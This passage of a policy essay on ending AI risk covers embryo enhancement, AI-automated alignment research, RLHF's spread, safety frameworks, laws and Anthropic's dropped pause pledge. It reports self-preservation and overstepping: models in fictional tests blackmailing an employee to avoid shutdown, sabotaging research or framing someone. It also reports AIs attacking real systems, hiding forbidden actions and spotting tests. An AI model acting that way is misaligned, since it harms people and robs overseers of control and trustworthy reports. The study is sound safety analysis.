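Services sold today fall well short of this. Some companies rank IVF embryos by predicted intelligence. Suppose a couple has ten embryos, siblings' IQs vary with a standard deviation of 11 points, and the correlation between the prediction and a child's eventual IQ is 0.2. The best of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so choosing the highest-scoring embryo would add about 1.54 × 0.2 × 11 = 3.4 points. Even with a correlation of 0.4, the gain would be less than seven points.

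Gene editing could in principle do more, but thousands of genetic variants influence intelligence, each very slightly, and nobody knows how to safely change that many in an embryo. Many countries forbid doctors to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited to make them resistant to HIV, and a court later sent him to prison for three years. Adults have even fewer options. Stimulants can help them concentrate, and brain implants have let paralysed people control computers, but neither makes people much better scientists.

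Enhancing children would also be slow, since a child born in 2027 would probably start research in about 2050. The plan therefore needs something else, such as the treaty that MIRI proposes, to hold off dangerous AI for decades. During such a halt, enhancement would be one of the better uses of the time.

The main ethical objections are that the children cannot consent, that an editing mistake could pass to their descendants, and that rich families would probably benefit first. Twentieth-century governments that wanted cleverer populations sterilised people against their will, which is a good reason to distrust any state programme. The lack of consent is not decisive on its own, since parents already make many choices for their children. But a project to produce alignment researchers would create people for a particular job, and they might not want it. If enhancement also changed their values,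 as in Cederborg's scenario, their goals might be quite different from what the project's founders intended.

### Why Yudkowsky preferred nanotechnology

AIs could do alignment research sooner than uploads or enhanced children could. In a 2021 debate with Yudkowsky, Ngo suggested that a pivotal act might be to make progress on alignment faster than people can. Yudkowsky replied that anyone able to align an AI well enough for that should use it for some easier pivotal act first.

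His reason was that solving alignment would involve writing AI code and modelling human psychology, the two jobs he considers even more dangerous than designing nanosystems. He would rather have an AI that knows how to build tiny machines than one that knows how to build its own successor and influence the people checking its work.

Ngo questioned whether an AI would be so dangerous if it only solved intellectual problems and did not act in the world. Yudkowsky answered that every output has effects in the world, whatever its developers call it, and that an AI powerful enough to understand a dangerous subject would easily see dangerous strategies. He expected any alignment method that worked in practice to consist mostly of keeping the AI from thinking about subjects it didn't need.

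Ngo based his hope on the differences between AIs and people. Evolution shaped humans to survive and compete, while developers can train an AI to answer questions. He imagined an AI that runs scientific experiments well for a few hours or days but loses track of its aims over a month, because nobody trained it to have a long memory. Such an AI might help solve alignment before any AI could take over the world.

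Yudkowsky doubted that developers could separate the abilities so neatly. In his analogy, training a system to drive red cars well also makes it nearly able to drive blue ones. He counted limiting an AI's memory among the obvious precautions, but he didn't think all of them together would make the problem safe.

Both arguments have held up fairly well. Developers have built AIs that do a great deal of intellectual work without trying to seize power, as Ngo expected. But they did not keep their AIs away from the subjects Yudkowsky most wanted them to avoid. The same general-purpose models write AI code and break into computer networks, and AI that can out-argue champion debaters already exists.

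### An AI that does only mathematics

Yudkowsky was much more hopeful about an AI confined to proving theorems. A computer can check a formal proof, so nobody has to trust the AI or understand its reasoning. But in science, people usually have to judge the answer, and the AI has to form hypotheses about the real world. It may also have to plan experiments, which means working out how to bring about particular effects. Yudkowsky said he would switch at once to a pivotal act that needed only a machine-readable proof, if someone found one.

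Arbital's theorem-proving AI is an extreme version that may only confirm that a chosen theorem has a proof. A computer checks each proof and then discards it, so the AI has almost no way to pass its operators a harmful message, but the operators also learn very little.

Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis without causing a disaster, but this doesn't show that developers can build a mathematician with no other dangerous abilities. Claude is a general-purpose AI, and related Claude models can find and exploit flaws in software. This fits Yudkowsky's car analogy, although companies have had little commercial reason to build a model that can only do mathematics.

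A perfectly safe mathematician would be a useful tool for alignment researchers, but they would still have to work out which theorems to ask for. Nobody knows how to write "this AI will do what its users intend" in a form that a computer can check. Researchers could prove something about a simplified model of an AI, but the proof would help only if the real system resembled the model closely enough, and a proof cannot establish that.

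### What AI researchers could do in 2026

Recent experiments have tested AIs on AI research in general, which requires many of the same skills as alignment research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Schwartz and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the main questions from two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days, internet access and thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and the papers' original authors reviewed the results.

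The agents did all the engineering without human help but made little progress on the research questions. Reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, with an extra run on GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra.

The researchers give their own account in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers but soon dropped them based on poor or artificial data. They abandoned their most ambitious aims within a day and never fundamentally changed course. Other AI tools pointed out many of the faults the human reviewers later found, but the agents responded mostly by adding caveats. They spent only $1,130 and $1,235 of their $3,000 model-usage budgets.

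Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AIs had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. But the company Prime Intellect found a similar weakness in its own tests. Its agents struggled to come up with new ideas, perhaps because they focused too much on code changes that other people had already proposed. For its next test, it used newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and gave them no internet access. The models differed widely in which experiments they chose, how carefully they ran them and how they interpreted noisy results. None produced a fundamentally new method, and the most successful runs relied on components similar to those in published research.

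AI is speeding up AI development. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes an eleven-week investigation of Anthropic by METR, an independent group that assesses AI risk. (RSI, or recursive self-improvement, means AI building better AI.) METR estimated that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It credited about 80% of the speed-up to the company's own AI, though Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that figure. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* says a simple extrapolation puts full RSI less than a year away.

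These findings are compatible if AI does most of the routine work while people supply a few important ideas. Anthropic said in June that people made only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about its research direction, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*. The tests suggest that those few decisions matter a great deal. They may matter even more in alignment, where there is no reliable score for detecting when an agent is on the wrong track.

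Faster research helps only if alignment speeds up more than the development of dangerous AI. Suppose that at today's pace alignment would take another 20 years and a dangerous AI another five. If AI makes both kinds of research four times as fast, alignment takes five years and the dangerous AI arrives in 15 months. Alignment comes first only if AI speeds it up more than four times as much as it speeds up the development of dangerous AI. METR's estimate covers abilities that are easy to measure, so it is not evidence that AI is speeding up alignment more, and is perhaps some reason to fear the opposite.

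Christiano wants each generation of aligned AIs to be about as capable as the unaligned AIs of its time, so alignment research only has to keep pace with AI progress, rather than solve a single problem before a deadline. He expects AI to automate his own job as well as the jobs of people who make AI more powerful, and he thinks it would be enough for both kinds of research to speed up equally. His view is reasonable as long as researchers can tell whether one generation is aligned before they rely on it to build the next.

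Telling good alignment research from bad is therefore critical. Suppose AIs propose 100 alignment methods, five of which would work. If reviewers approve 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones, they approve about 14 methods, and two-thirds of those fail. That share would be higher if the AIs' reports overstated their results, and an AI that tried to deceive its reviewers could do much more damage.

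Mayer finds it more promising to have AIs look for ways an alignment method could fail. If half the problems they report are harmless, researchers have wasted some time, but no one has trusted an unsafe AI. Convincing evidence of real problems might also persuade developers to stop. Looking for failures would suit today's agents better than inventing a complete solution, since AI reviewers already noticed many of the faults in the two rejected papers.

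### Whether someone must still use force

Even if the uploads or AIs find a reliable way to align a superintelligence, a careless developer could still ignore it. Mayer argues that preventing every misaligned AI requires a great deal of control over the world, so any pivotal act must eventually lead to a structure powerful enough to exert that control. A fast upload might take control itself, or it might solve alignment and leave control to an aligned AI.

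Mayer also describes an apparent counterexample, in which someone writes an article so clear and popular that everyone who might accidentally build a misaligned AI reads it and learns how not to. Nobody has to give orders, but Mayer still calls this a controlling structure, spread across the readers' brains. If the term is that broad, his claim is nearly true by definition, because anything that prevents misaligned AI would count.

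The claim is stronger if it means that someone will eventually have to coerce somebody, but that doesn't always follow. If the solution has no drawbacks and makes AI more useful, developers might all adopt it once its owners share it. But the alignment tax might be high, or someone might want to build a destructive AI on purpose. Mayer acknowledges that his article would not stop that person. In either case, governments would need laws, inspections and perhaps sabotage, and the research would only have delayed coercion.

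It could still make the coercion much milder. People would have to give up something valuable under a ban on all advanced AI, but if only unaligned AI were banned, they could have nearly the same thing in a safer form. Governments had a similar advantage when they agreed in 1987 to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. They restricted trade with countries outside the agreement, but nobody had to give up refrigerators, because industry was developing substitutes for the chemicals.

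The owners of the alignment solution might not wait for governments. Even if Arbital's uploads did a thousand years of research in 37 days, most parliaments would need longer than that to pass a law requiring anyone to use the results. If the owners used the solution to build an aligned superintelligence, they could shut down their rivals themselves, and a lead of only a few months would give them a strong reason to do so.

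## Publishing alignment techniques

A laboratory that finds a way to align powerful AI could publish the method, with its code and test results, for anyone to use. Other developers would adopt it because it was cheap or made their own models better. The laboratory wouldn't need a powerful AI to publish the method, although AI systems that do research might help find it.

Publication would end the acute risk period only if all of these were true:

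- The method works on the most capable AIs, including ones that nobody has built yet.
- Its alignment tax is low enough for developers to accept.
- Every developer able to build a dangerous AI learns of the method.
- All of them use it, and use it properly.

A published alignment technique can easily reach every developer, since even a secret military project can download a paper, but getting all of them to use the technique is much harder.

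### Ten developers

Suppose ten developers could build a dangerous AI, and each independently adopts the method with probability 0.9. The chance that all ten adopt it is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If each adopts it with probability 0.99, the chance is about 90%. But cheaper computing and open-weight models could increase the number of capable developers. With 100 developers, each adopting it with probability 0.99, the chance that all of them do is only about 37%.

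Real developers' decisions are correlated, because they hire from the same pool of researchers, use much of the same software and compete for the same customers. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the method becomes part of everyone's standard tools. If it does, each developer has a 99% chance of adopting it, and if it doesn't, each has a 54% chance. Any one developer is still 90% likely to adopt it, and the expected number of holdouts is still one. But the chance that all ten adopt it is 72%, compared with 35% if they decided independently, because holdouts tend to occur together.

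This difference matters for superintelligence, though it would hardly matter for most technologies. If 90% of drivers wear seat belts, society gets most of the benefit, and the remaining drivers mainly endanger themselves. But if nine of ten AI developers are careful and the tenth builds an uncontrollable superintelligence, it could kill the other nine's customers too. The nine might survive if their aligned AIs could contain the tenth's, but then they would be relying on defence as well as publication.

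Developers who share an alignment method also share its flaws. If ten developers each used a different method, and each method had an independent 90% chance of working, the chance that all ten worked would be about 35%. If they all used the same method, it would have a 90% chance of working for all of them and would otherwise fail for all of them. Sharing is better if a single failure would be fatal, but worse if the successful developers could have contained the failure, because a shared flaw would leave nobody to do it.

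### What developers would pay

*DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* lists the extra cost of an aligned AGI among the questions behind the team's disagreements. A company will usually accept this cost if it expects a larger benefit for itself, such as a better product or fewer lawsuits. It has much less reason to consider the protection it gives everyone else. Publishing an alignment technique saves other companies the cost of inventing it, but they still have to pay to use it.

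Delay can be the biggest drawback of safety work in a race. In November 2026, Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. A company three months ahead of its rivals could delay that long once and keep its lead, but a company only one month ahead would fall behind.

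Some recent methods need far less compute. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents devised training methods to correct ten known faults, including deception and flattery. Each agent trained its target model for about half an hour on a single GPU. The best methods greatly reduced the faults while largely preserving the model's general abilities, and they also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

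Public tests could already measure all ten faults. Nobody has a comparable test for whether a superintelligence is aligned, so the tax for aligning one could be much higher. Customers also may not demand that companies accept that tax. Christiano expects that companies will probably be able to build valuable products without solving alignment, and that ordinary commercial failures therefore won't force them to solve it in time.

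Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks companies can create other incentives. He asks new employees who chose Anthropic for one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down. In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he writes that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few people. Mowshowitz likes the effect but suspects some recruits give the reason they think Anthropic wants to hear. He also objects that Anthropic's lead in AI encourages others to race, and that its best practices are still far from adequate.

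### From a 2017 paper to ChatGPT

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the clearest example of competitors adopting a published alignment technique. People compare pairs of answers from an AI, and a second model learns to predict which they will prefer. The developer then trains the AI to give answers that the second model scores highly. Christiano began developing the technique in the mid-2010s, according to *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025).

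| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| June 2017 | Researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind, including Christiano and Amodei, publish the method |
| January 2022 | OpenAI introduces InstructGPT, a version of its GPT-3 language model trained with RLHF |
| April 2022 | Anthropic publishes its own work on RLHF for a helpful and harmless assistant |
| September 2022 | DeepMind presents Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF |
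| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| July 2023 | Meta releases Llama 2, an open-weight family whose chat models use RLHF |

The alignment tax was low. By OpenAI's figures, the extra training for the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The new models did somewhat worse on a few standard language tests, but OpenAI recovered most of that loss by including some of GPT-3's original training data in the extra training.

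More than five years passed between the first RLHF paper and ChatGPT, but competitors adopted the method within months once it was clearly useful for chatbots. It spread through people changing companies as well as through papers, since Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI to found Anthropic. A laboratory that published its alignment method only after building the first AGI might have about half a year before others caught up, so the method would need to spread as fast as RLHF did in 2022.

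### Tests, findings and promises

Developers have also shared tools for finding misbehaviour. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, an open-source program for testing language models. One AI simulates a situation for the model under test, and another scores the transcript for faults such as deception. AISI used an early version to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Petri 2.0* (January 2026) added 70 scenarios and new ways to make the tests realistic.

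Anthropic then handed control of Petri's development to Meridian Labs, an AI evaluation nonprofit, as Mitchell (2026) reported in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* on 8 May. Anthropic said independence would help others see the results as neutral. That removes one reason for a competitor to avoid Petri, but Anthropic's announcement lists AISI as an outside user and doesn't mention any rival developer. A rival could run the tests privately, but it would still have to fix any problems it found.

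A published finding can also change what a competitor studies. When Anthropic tested Sonnet 4.5, the model appeared perfectly aligned, but it had recognised that it was being tested. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, whose team at Google DeepMind studies what happens inside AI models, says Anthropic's work on this problem influenced the team. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) announced a shift from trying to explain models completely to solving practical safety problems.

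AI laboratories have made broad promises to share alignment techniques. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said it expected to publish less of its research overall but to put more weight on sharing safety research. In 2023 it set up a team to solve superintelligence alignment within four years and said it planned to share the results widely, including for use on other companies' models. It disbanded the team less than a year later. Anthropic says it wants its alignment tools to be open and useful to all AI developers. Each company can still decide what to publish and when, so these promises give little assurance that a company would share a method worth billions of dollars.

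### How far alignment training carries over

RLHF spread widely but stopped being enough when AIs began to act as agents. Anthropic had trained Claude 4 to be harmless almost entirely through conversations, mostly using RLHF. It then tested how the models behaved with tools and goals. In one fictional scenario, some models tried to blackmail an employee after reading in company emails that he was having an affair and was about to shut them down.

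In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried several ways to correct this. They measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime in fictional dilemmas.

| Extra training | Amount of text, in tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
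| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More of the examples with reasons | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Conversations in which the AI advises people on their own ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The advice conversations contained about one twenty-eighth as much text as the largest set of examples but worked just as well, even though the AI in them faced no dilemma itself and used no tools. The model trained on the advice conversations also did best on a broader set of tests. Training on situations like the three dilemmas improved scores on those dilemmas without reducing misbehaviour in the broader tests, so a developer who copied only that approach could make its AI look safer than it is.

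Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave and why, and on stories about admirable AIs. This cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in one experiment. In tests on a smaller model, the benefits lasted through later reinforcement learning.

These results are encouraging for anyone who hopes to publish a general method, but they depend heavily on the details. To make the advice conversations, Claude drafted answers and then rewrote them to fit the constitution. Without the rewriting, misbehaviour was 19% instead of about 1%. Kutasov and colleagues hope other laboratories can use their methods, but warn that those laboratories' models may respond differently and that their account may leave out some important details. They experimented mainly on small and medium-sized models. Anthropic has applied the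 methods to all its production models since Claude Opus 4.5, but has not systematically studied how the effect changes with scale.

A model with a perfect test score can still fail in rare cases. If it behaves well in 3,000 independent trials, its true failure rate could still be about one in 1,000, using the usual 95% confidence limit. At that rate, it would fail about 1,000 times in a million similar situations. The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* calls whether they do a central research question, because models are getting better at spotting artificial tests. But OpenAI found that models with better test scores tended to behave better in real use, so the tests still help to compare models.

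Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, the company's assessment was less hopeful. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Claude and other AIs have attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions. Some attacks happened during hacking tests that developers had failed to isolate from the internet, so alignment training was not the only safeguard that failed. Lindsey adds that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve many more problems than earlier models without writing out its reasoning, which makes future failures harder to notice.

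The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues show that some training carries over from conversations to quite different tests, while Lindsey describes how often training fails to carry over. Neither gives good reason to expect today's methods to align a superintelligence. Evan Hubinger, who also works at Anthropic, holds a similar view in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). He considers most current language models pretty well aligned but remains very worried about future ones.

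### Safety that sells

Nielsen argues that alignment research can increase the danger even when it succeeds. RLHF made chatbots much politer, which helped ChatGPT become one of the fastest-adopted consumer products in history. Its success attracted enormous amounts of money and many talented people to the race for superintelligence. He fears that many alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have made human extinction or something similarly bad more likely, though he desperately hopes he is wrong.

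Suppose publishing a technique lowers the chance of catastrophe by r percentage points but brings dangerous AI forward by d years, and that each lost year of preparation would have lowered the chance by v points. Publishing lowers the chance overall if r exceeds d × v. If r is 5 and v is 3, publishing is worthwhile as long as it brings dangerous AI forward by less than 20 months. Nobody knows the real numbers for RLHF, partly because companies had strong commercial reasons to find some way of making chatbots pleasant to use.

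Much of the acceleration that Nielsen describes came from selling ChatGPT. OpenAI could have kept RLHF secret and still started a race by releasing the product. His objection therefore applies more strongly to developing such techniques for commercial AI than to publishing them afterwards. Publication does still let competitors improve their products sooner. Companies most readily adopt techniques that make their AI more useful, and those techniques are also the most likely to speed up development. A technique that only makes AI safer avoids this problem, but companies have less reason to use it.

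Petri is a better candidate on this measure, because outsiders can use it to examine AI companies. Nielsen judges work by whether it makes the companies more powerful or builds up the rest of society, especially its governments and defences. Giving testing tools to a nonprofit and a public institute builds up the rest of society to some extent.

Nielsen's deeper objection is that control of AI is not the main issue. A superintelligence that perfectly obeyed its users could help one of them make a weapon capable of killing most of humanity. Even if every developer adopted an alignment technique, people would still need laws and other institutions to decide what users may do with AI.

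### Readers with other plans

People can also use safety research for purposes its publishers would oppose. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers et al., 2026) describes a method for training a model on documents about the principles it should follow before giving it examples of good behaviour. Two models given identical examples can then adopt different values, depending on the principles in the documents. Li and colleagues used the method to reduce misbehaviour and published it with code. A dictator could use the same method to train an AI to put loyalty to the regime above everything else.

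Published tests can also help a careless company, which could train its model on the test scenarios until it passed and then advertise the result. Laboratories could limit this by keeping some scenarios secret or by sharing sensitive methods only with developers they trust, though selective sharing might exclude the developers who most need help.

Removing safeguards can be easy once a model's parameters are public. Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an open-weight model far more helpful to someone trying to make a pandemic virus. Nielsen also observed in 2025 that DeepSeek's AI seemed to have few or no safeguards against biological misuse, although American companies had built such safeguards into their models.

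Publishing an alignment technique can help developers who don't know how to align their AI, and may persuade those who doubt the danger. It cannot stop anyone who wants a destructive AI, or who would rather win the race than spend the extra time and resources alignment requires.

### An offer anyone can refuse

Publication is the least coercive of the proposals because people are free to ignore what is published. The publisher destroys no property, threatens nobody and asks for no authority over other developers, so it needs much less legitimacy than a government that closes data centres. But if Nielsen is right that the work speeds up dangerous AI, publication still imposes risks on people who had no say. The publisher also can't withdraw a technique once others have copied it.

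Most alignment papers fall well short of Arbital's definition of a pivotal act because each is one contribution to a large field. A complete solution that developers could adopt at little expense could meet it. Suppose humanity has a 10% chance of a good outcome, but a good outcome is certain if a published method works on superintelligence and all ten capable developers use it. If the method has a 90% chance of working and each developer independently adopts it with probability 0.9, the overall chance of a good outcome rises to 38%. If each adopts it with probability 0.99, the chance rises to 83%, close to the 90% in Arbital's example of a pivotal change. Whether the discovery is pivotal could therefore depend on how widely developers adopt it.

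A pivotal act in the usual sense also requires people to use a powerful AI, which isn't needed to publish a paper. If a weak AI helped to find such a solution and every developer adopted it, the result would come close to the weak pivotal act that Yudkowsky says does not exist. He could fairly answer that nobody has found the solution, and that an AI able to find it might already be dangerous.

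## Industry standards and an agreed slower pace

An industry standard here is a shared rule about what every company must do before it trains, uses or releases a dangerous model. A company that ignores a standard may face anything from bad publicity to a large fine, whereas it can ignore a published alignment technique without penalty. Careful developers have a selfish reason to want a standard, because the alignment tax won't put them behind if all their competitors have to bear it too.

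### One rule, step by step

To restrain a developer, a rule needs a capability threshold, a test of whether a model has crossed it, a safeguard the developer must then have in place, and a consequence if the safeguard is missing. AI companies publish such rules in documents called frontier safety frameworks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a rule about AI that does AI research. Such an AI could bring on every other danger very quickly.

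The threshold is an AI that could fit two years of progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. Readers found this ambiguous. In April, Anthropic (2026) explained that the pace at which AI abilities improve must double. Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough, because they might still have to wait for chips.

The test is much harder to apply. If the evaluator METR was right that Anthropic was improving its AI twice as fast as a year earlier, with 80% of the speed-up due to AI, then AI alone had raised the pace to 1.8 times the old one, just under the threshold. But METR's plausible range for the overall pace was 1.3 to 3 times. With the same 80% share, AI alone would have raised the pace to between 1.24 and 2.6 times the old one, so Anthropic could have been well below the threshold or well above it. METR also used a different baseline from the test, comparing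 Anthropic with itself in 2025.

Anthropic recommends a more demanding safeguard for the whole industry than it plans to adopt itself. It says a developer past the threshold should make a strong argument that nobody, including the company's own chief executive and teams backed by the most capable states, could cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model. The developer should also show that the model is unlikely to cause one by itself. Anthropic itself plans to keep and analyse records of all critical development work, test Claude's behaviour systematically, work on stronger security, and publish a risk report that at least one outside expert has reviewed.

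Anthropic won't commit to the industry-wide list unless other developers follow it too. If its model crossed the threshold and its safeguards fell short of that list, the company would have to describe the risk publicly, but it could continue.

### From promises to fines

Governments have tried to make such rules common to all developers. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. By METR's count, twelve of the twenty had published a framework by late 2025. A few Chinese companies signed, but DeepSeek and Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, did not.

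Some of this has since become law. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that company frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act.

| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Whom they cover | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company frameworks | Voluntary; the company can rewrite its own | The company that wrote them | Mostly the company | None |
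| Seoul commitments | Voluntary | Twenty companies | Nobody | None |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, but a recognised way to comply with the AI Act | Companies that sign, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | The European Commission's AI Office | Through the AI Act |
| SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | California officials | Up to $1 million per violation |
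| EU AI Act, on general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | Providers that put models on the EU market, with the strictest duties normally starting at 10²⁵ FLOP | The AI Office | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must report serious safety incidents, usually within 15 days, and tell the state about catastrophic risks from models they use only internally. The law also protects employees who report dangers. But it lets each company set its own thresholds and safeguards, requires no outside audit, and gives the state no power to stop a training run. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, or 0.002% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year.

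SB 53 also has a loophole. In addition to its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic wrote a separate document to satisfy the law. Mowshowitz takes this as proof that a company can give the government one framework and run itself by another.

The European rules go further. A company that signs the safety chapter of the EU code must assess the risk of losing control of its AI, along with the risks of weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It may proceed with a model only if it judges those risks acceptable. Meta refused to sign the code, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, but both must still show that they comply with the AI Act. The maximum fine would be $1.5 billion for a company with $50 billion in revenue. The Commission can also order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market.

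The EU has therefore supplied the consequence that Anthropic's framework lacks, but it lets each company write its own criteria for an acceptable risk. An official can object that the criteria are too weak, but would need a good argument about a subject that the company's researchers understand better than the official does.

### The promise to pause

Anthropic's framework once required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The company dropped this commitment in February 2026.

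Anthropic said that the danger depends on every developer. If one paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the rest. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company also blamed the lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost.

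The reasoning is sound if pausing would give the lead to someone worse, but every other developer believes the same about pausing. Anthropic admits that the situation it describes had not yet arisen. It gave up the promise before keeping it had required any sacrifice, which gives little reason to rely on voluntary commitments later, when the sacrifice will be greater. The new policy is also hard to reconcile with the pledge Anthropic signed in Seoul, which had no exception for careless competitors.

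Anthropic had loosened its rules before. On 14 May 2025, it amended its security standard for dangerous models so that the standard no longer had to cover sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, it applied the standard to a new model, Claude Opus 4. The change may have been reasonable, since few companies could stop such an insider, but a rule is weak if the company it binds can change it just before it applies.

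Anthropic has replaced its old promise with commitments that depend on its competitors. It aims to follow its industry-wide recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. *Same Song, New Ticker*, on the blog Tech Trenches, calls an earlier pledge of this kind one "that never has to be kept", because some rival will always refuse. Most arms control works through conditional promises, so this criticism is too harsh, but AI companies mostly can't inspect each other the way parties to an arms treaty can.

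OpenAI made a more unusual promise in its 2018 charter. If a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and assist it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. This could in principle end a race without coercion, but OpenAI would decide whether the rival was close enough, safe enough and similar enough in its values, and a company that has raised enormous sums to win would rarely conclude that a rival met all three conditions. OpenAI and Anthropic were still competing hard in December 2026, although both had described AGI or something like it as near. By contrast with the charter, OpenAI's safety framework has since 2025 allowed the company to adjust its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

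Companies do still slow down voluntarily. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after its agents attacked Hugging Face, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), and Anthropic held back its Mythos model for about four months and later delayed training the next one. These decisions probably made both companies safer, but they do little to slow the race, because a rival can't plan around a pause that may end whenever the company is satisfied.

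### What the companies asked for in 2026

By the summer many developers were saying openly that they could not solve this alone. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported that 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July. The number soon passed 1,200. The signatories, who included chief executives and chief scientists, asked the American government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to slow automated AI development deliberately, but they did not ask for a pause. The full text, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, says that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally.

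The government responded with the White House Accord of 29 September. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it. The heads of Microsoft and AMD and the founder of Amazon attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Each signatory is to set up internal controls and a team to check them, appoint an external auditor, and form an independent committee of its board. The voluntary accord names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so two companies could both comply while measuring different things.

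Outside evaluators working inside the companies may prove more important. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, promised them employee-like access to Anthropic, modeled on bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's staff. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, highlights Amodei's reason: however long a company's own reports are, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

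Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six METR employees had started. The company can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Mowshowitz praises both companies but says neither has given evaluators everything an employee would see. The evaluators also have no power to stop anything. They are useful because conditional promises to slow down require a rival or a government to believe a company's claim that it has slowed down, and the evaluators could eventually make that possible.

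On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a federal law that would make much of this mandatory. Companies would have to assess risks before training an advanced model or using it internally, submit to independent tests, admit embedded evaluators, and meet safety thresholds before advancing further. The government could block training or release. After building a much stronger model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one. States could pass stricter laws, and companies would remain liable for harm. Amodei rejects a general pause because he thinks AI can be built safely and doesn't want authoritarian states to build it first.

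The waiting period is the most novel part. Suppose a company takes four months to build each model with help from the last one. A 90-day wait would stretch the cycle to seven months, so the company would produce fewer than two generations a year instead of three. If AI cut the building time to two weeks, the company could produce 26 generations a year without the wait but only between three and five with it. The wait therefore slows development most when self-improvement is fastest. But it doesn't restrict how much better each generation may be, and the company could keep using the previous model for research during the wait.

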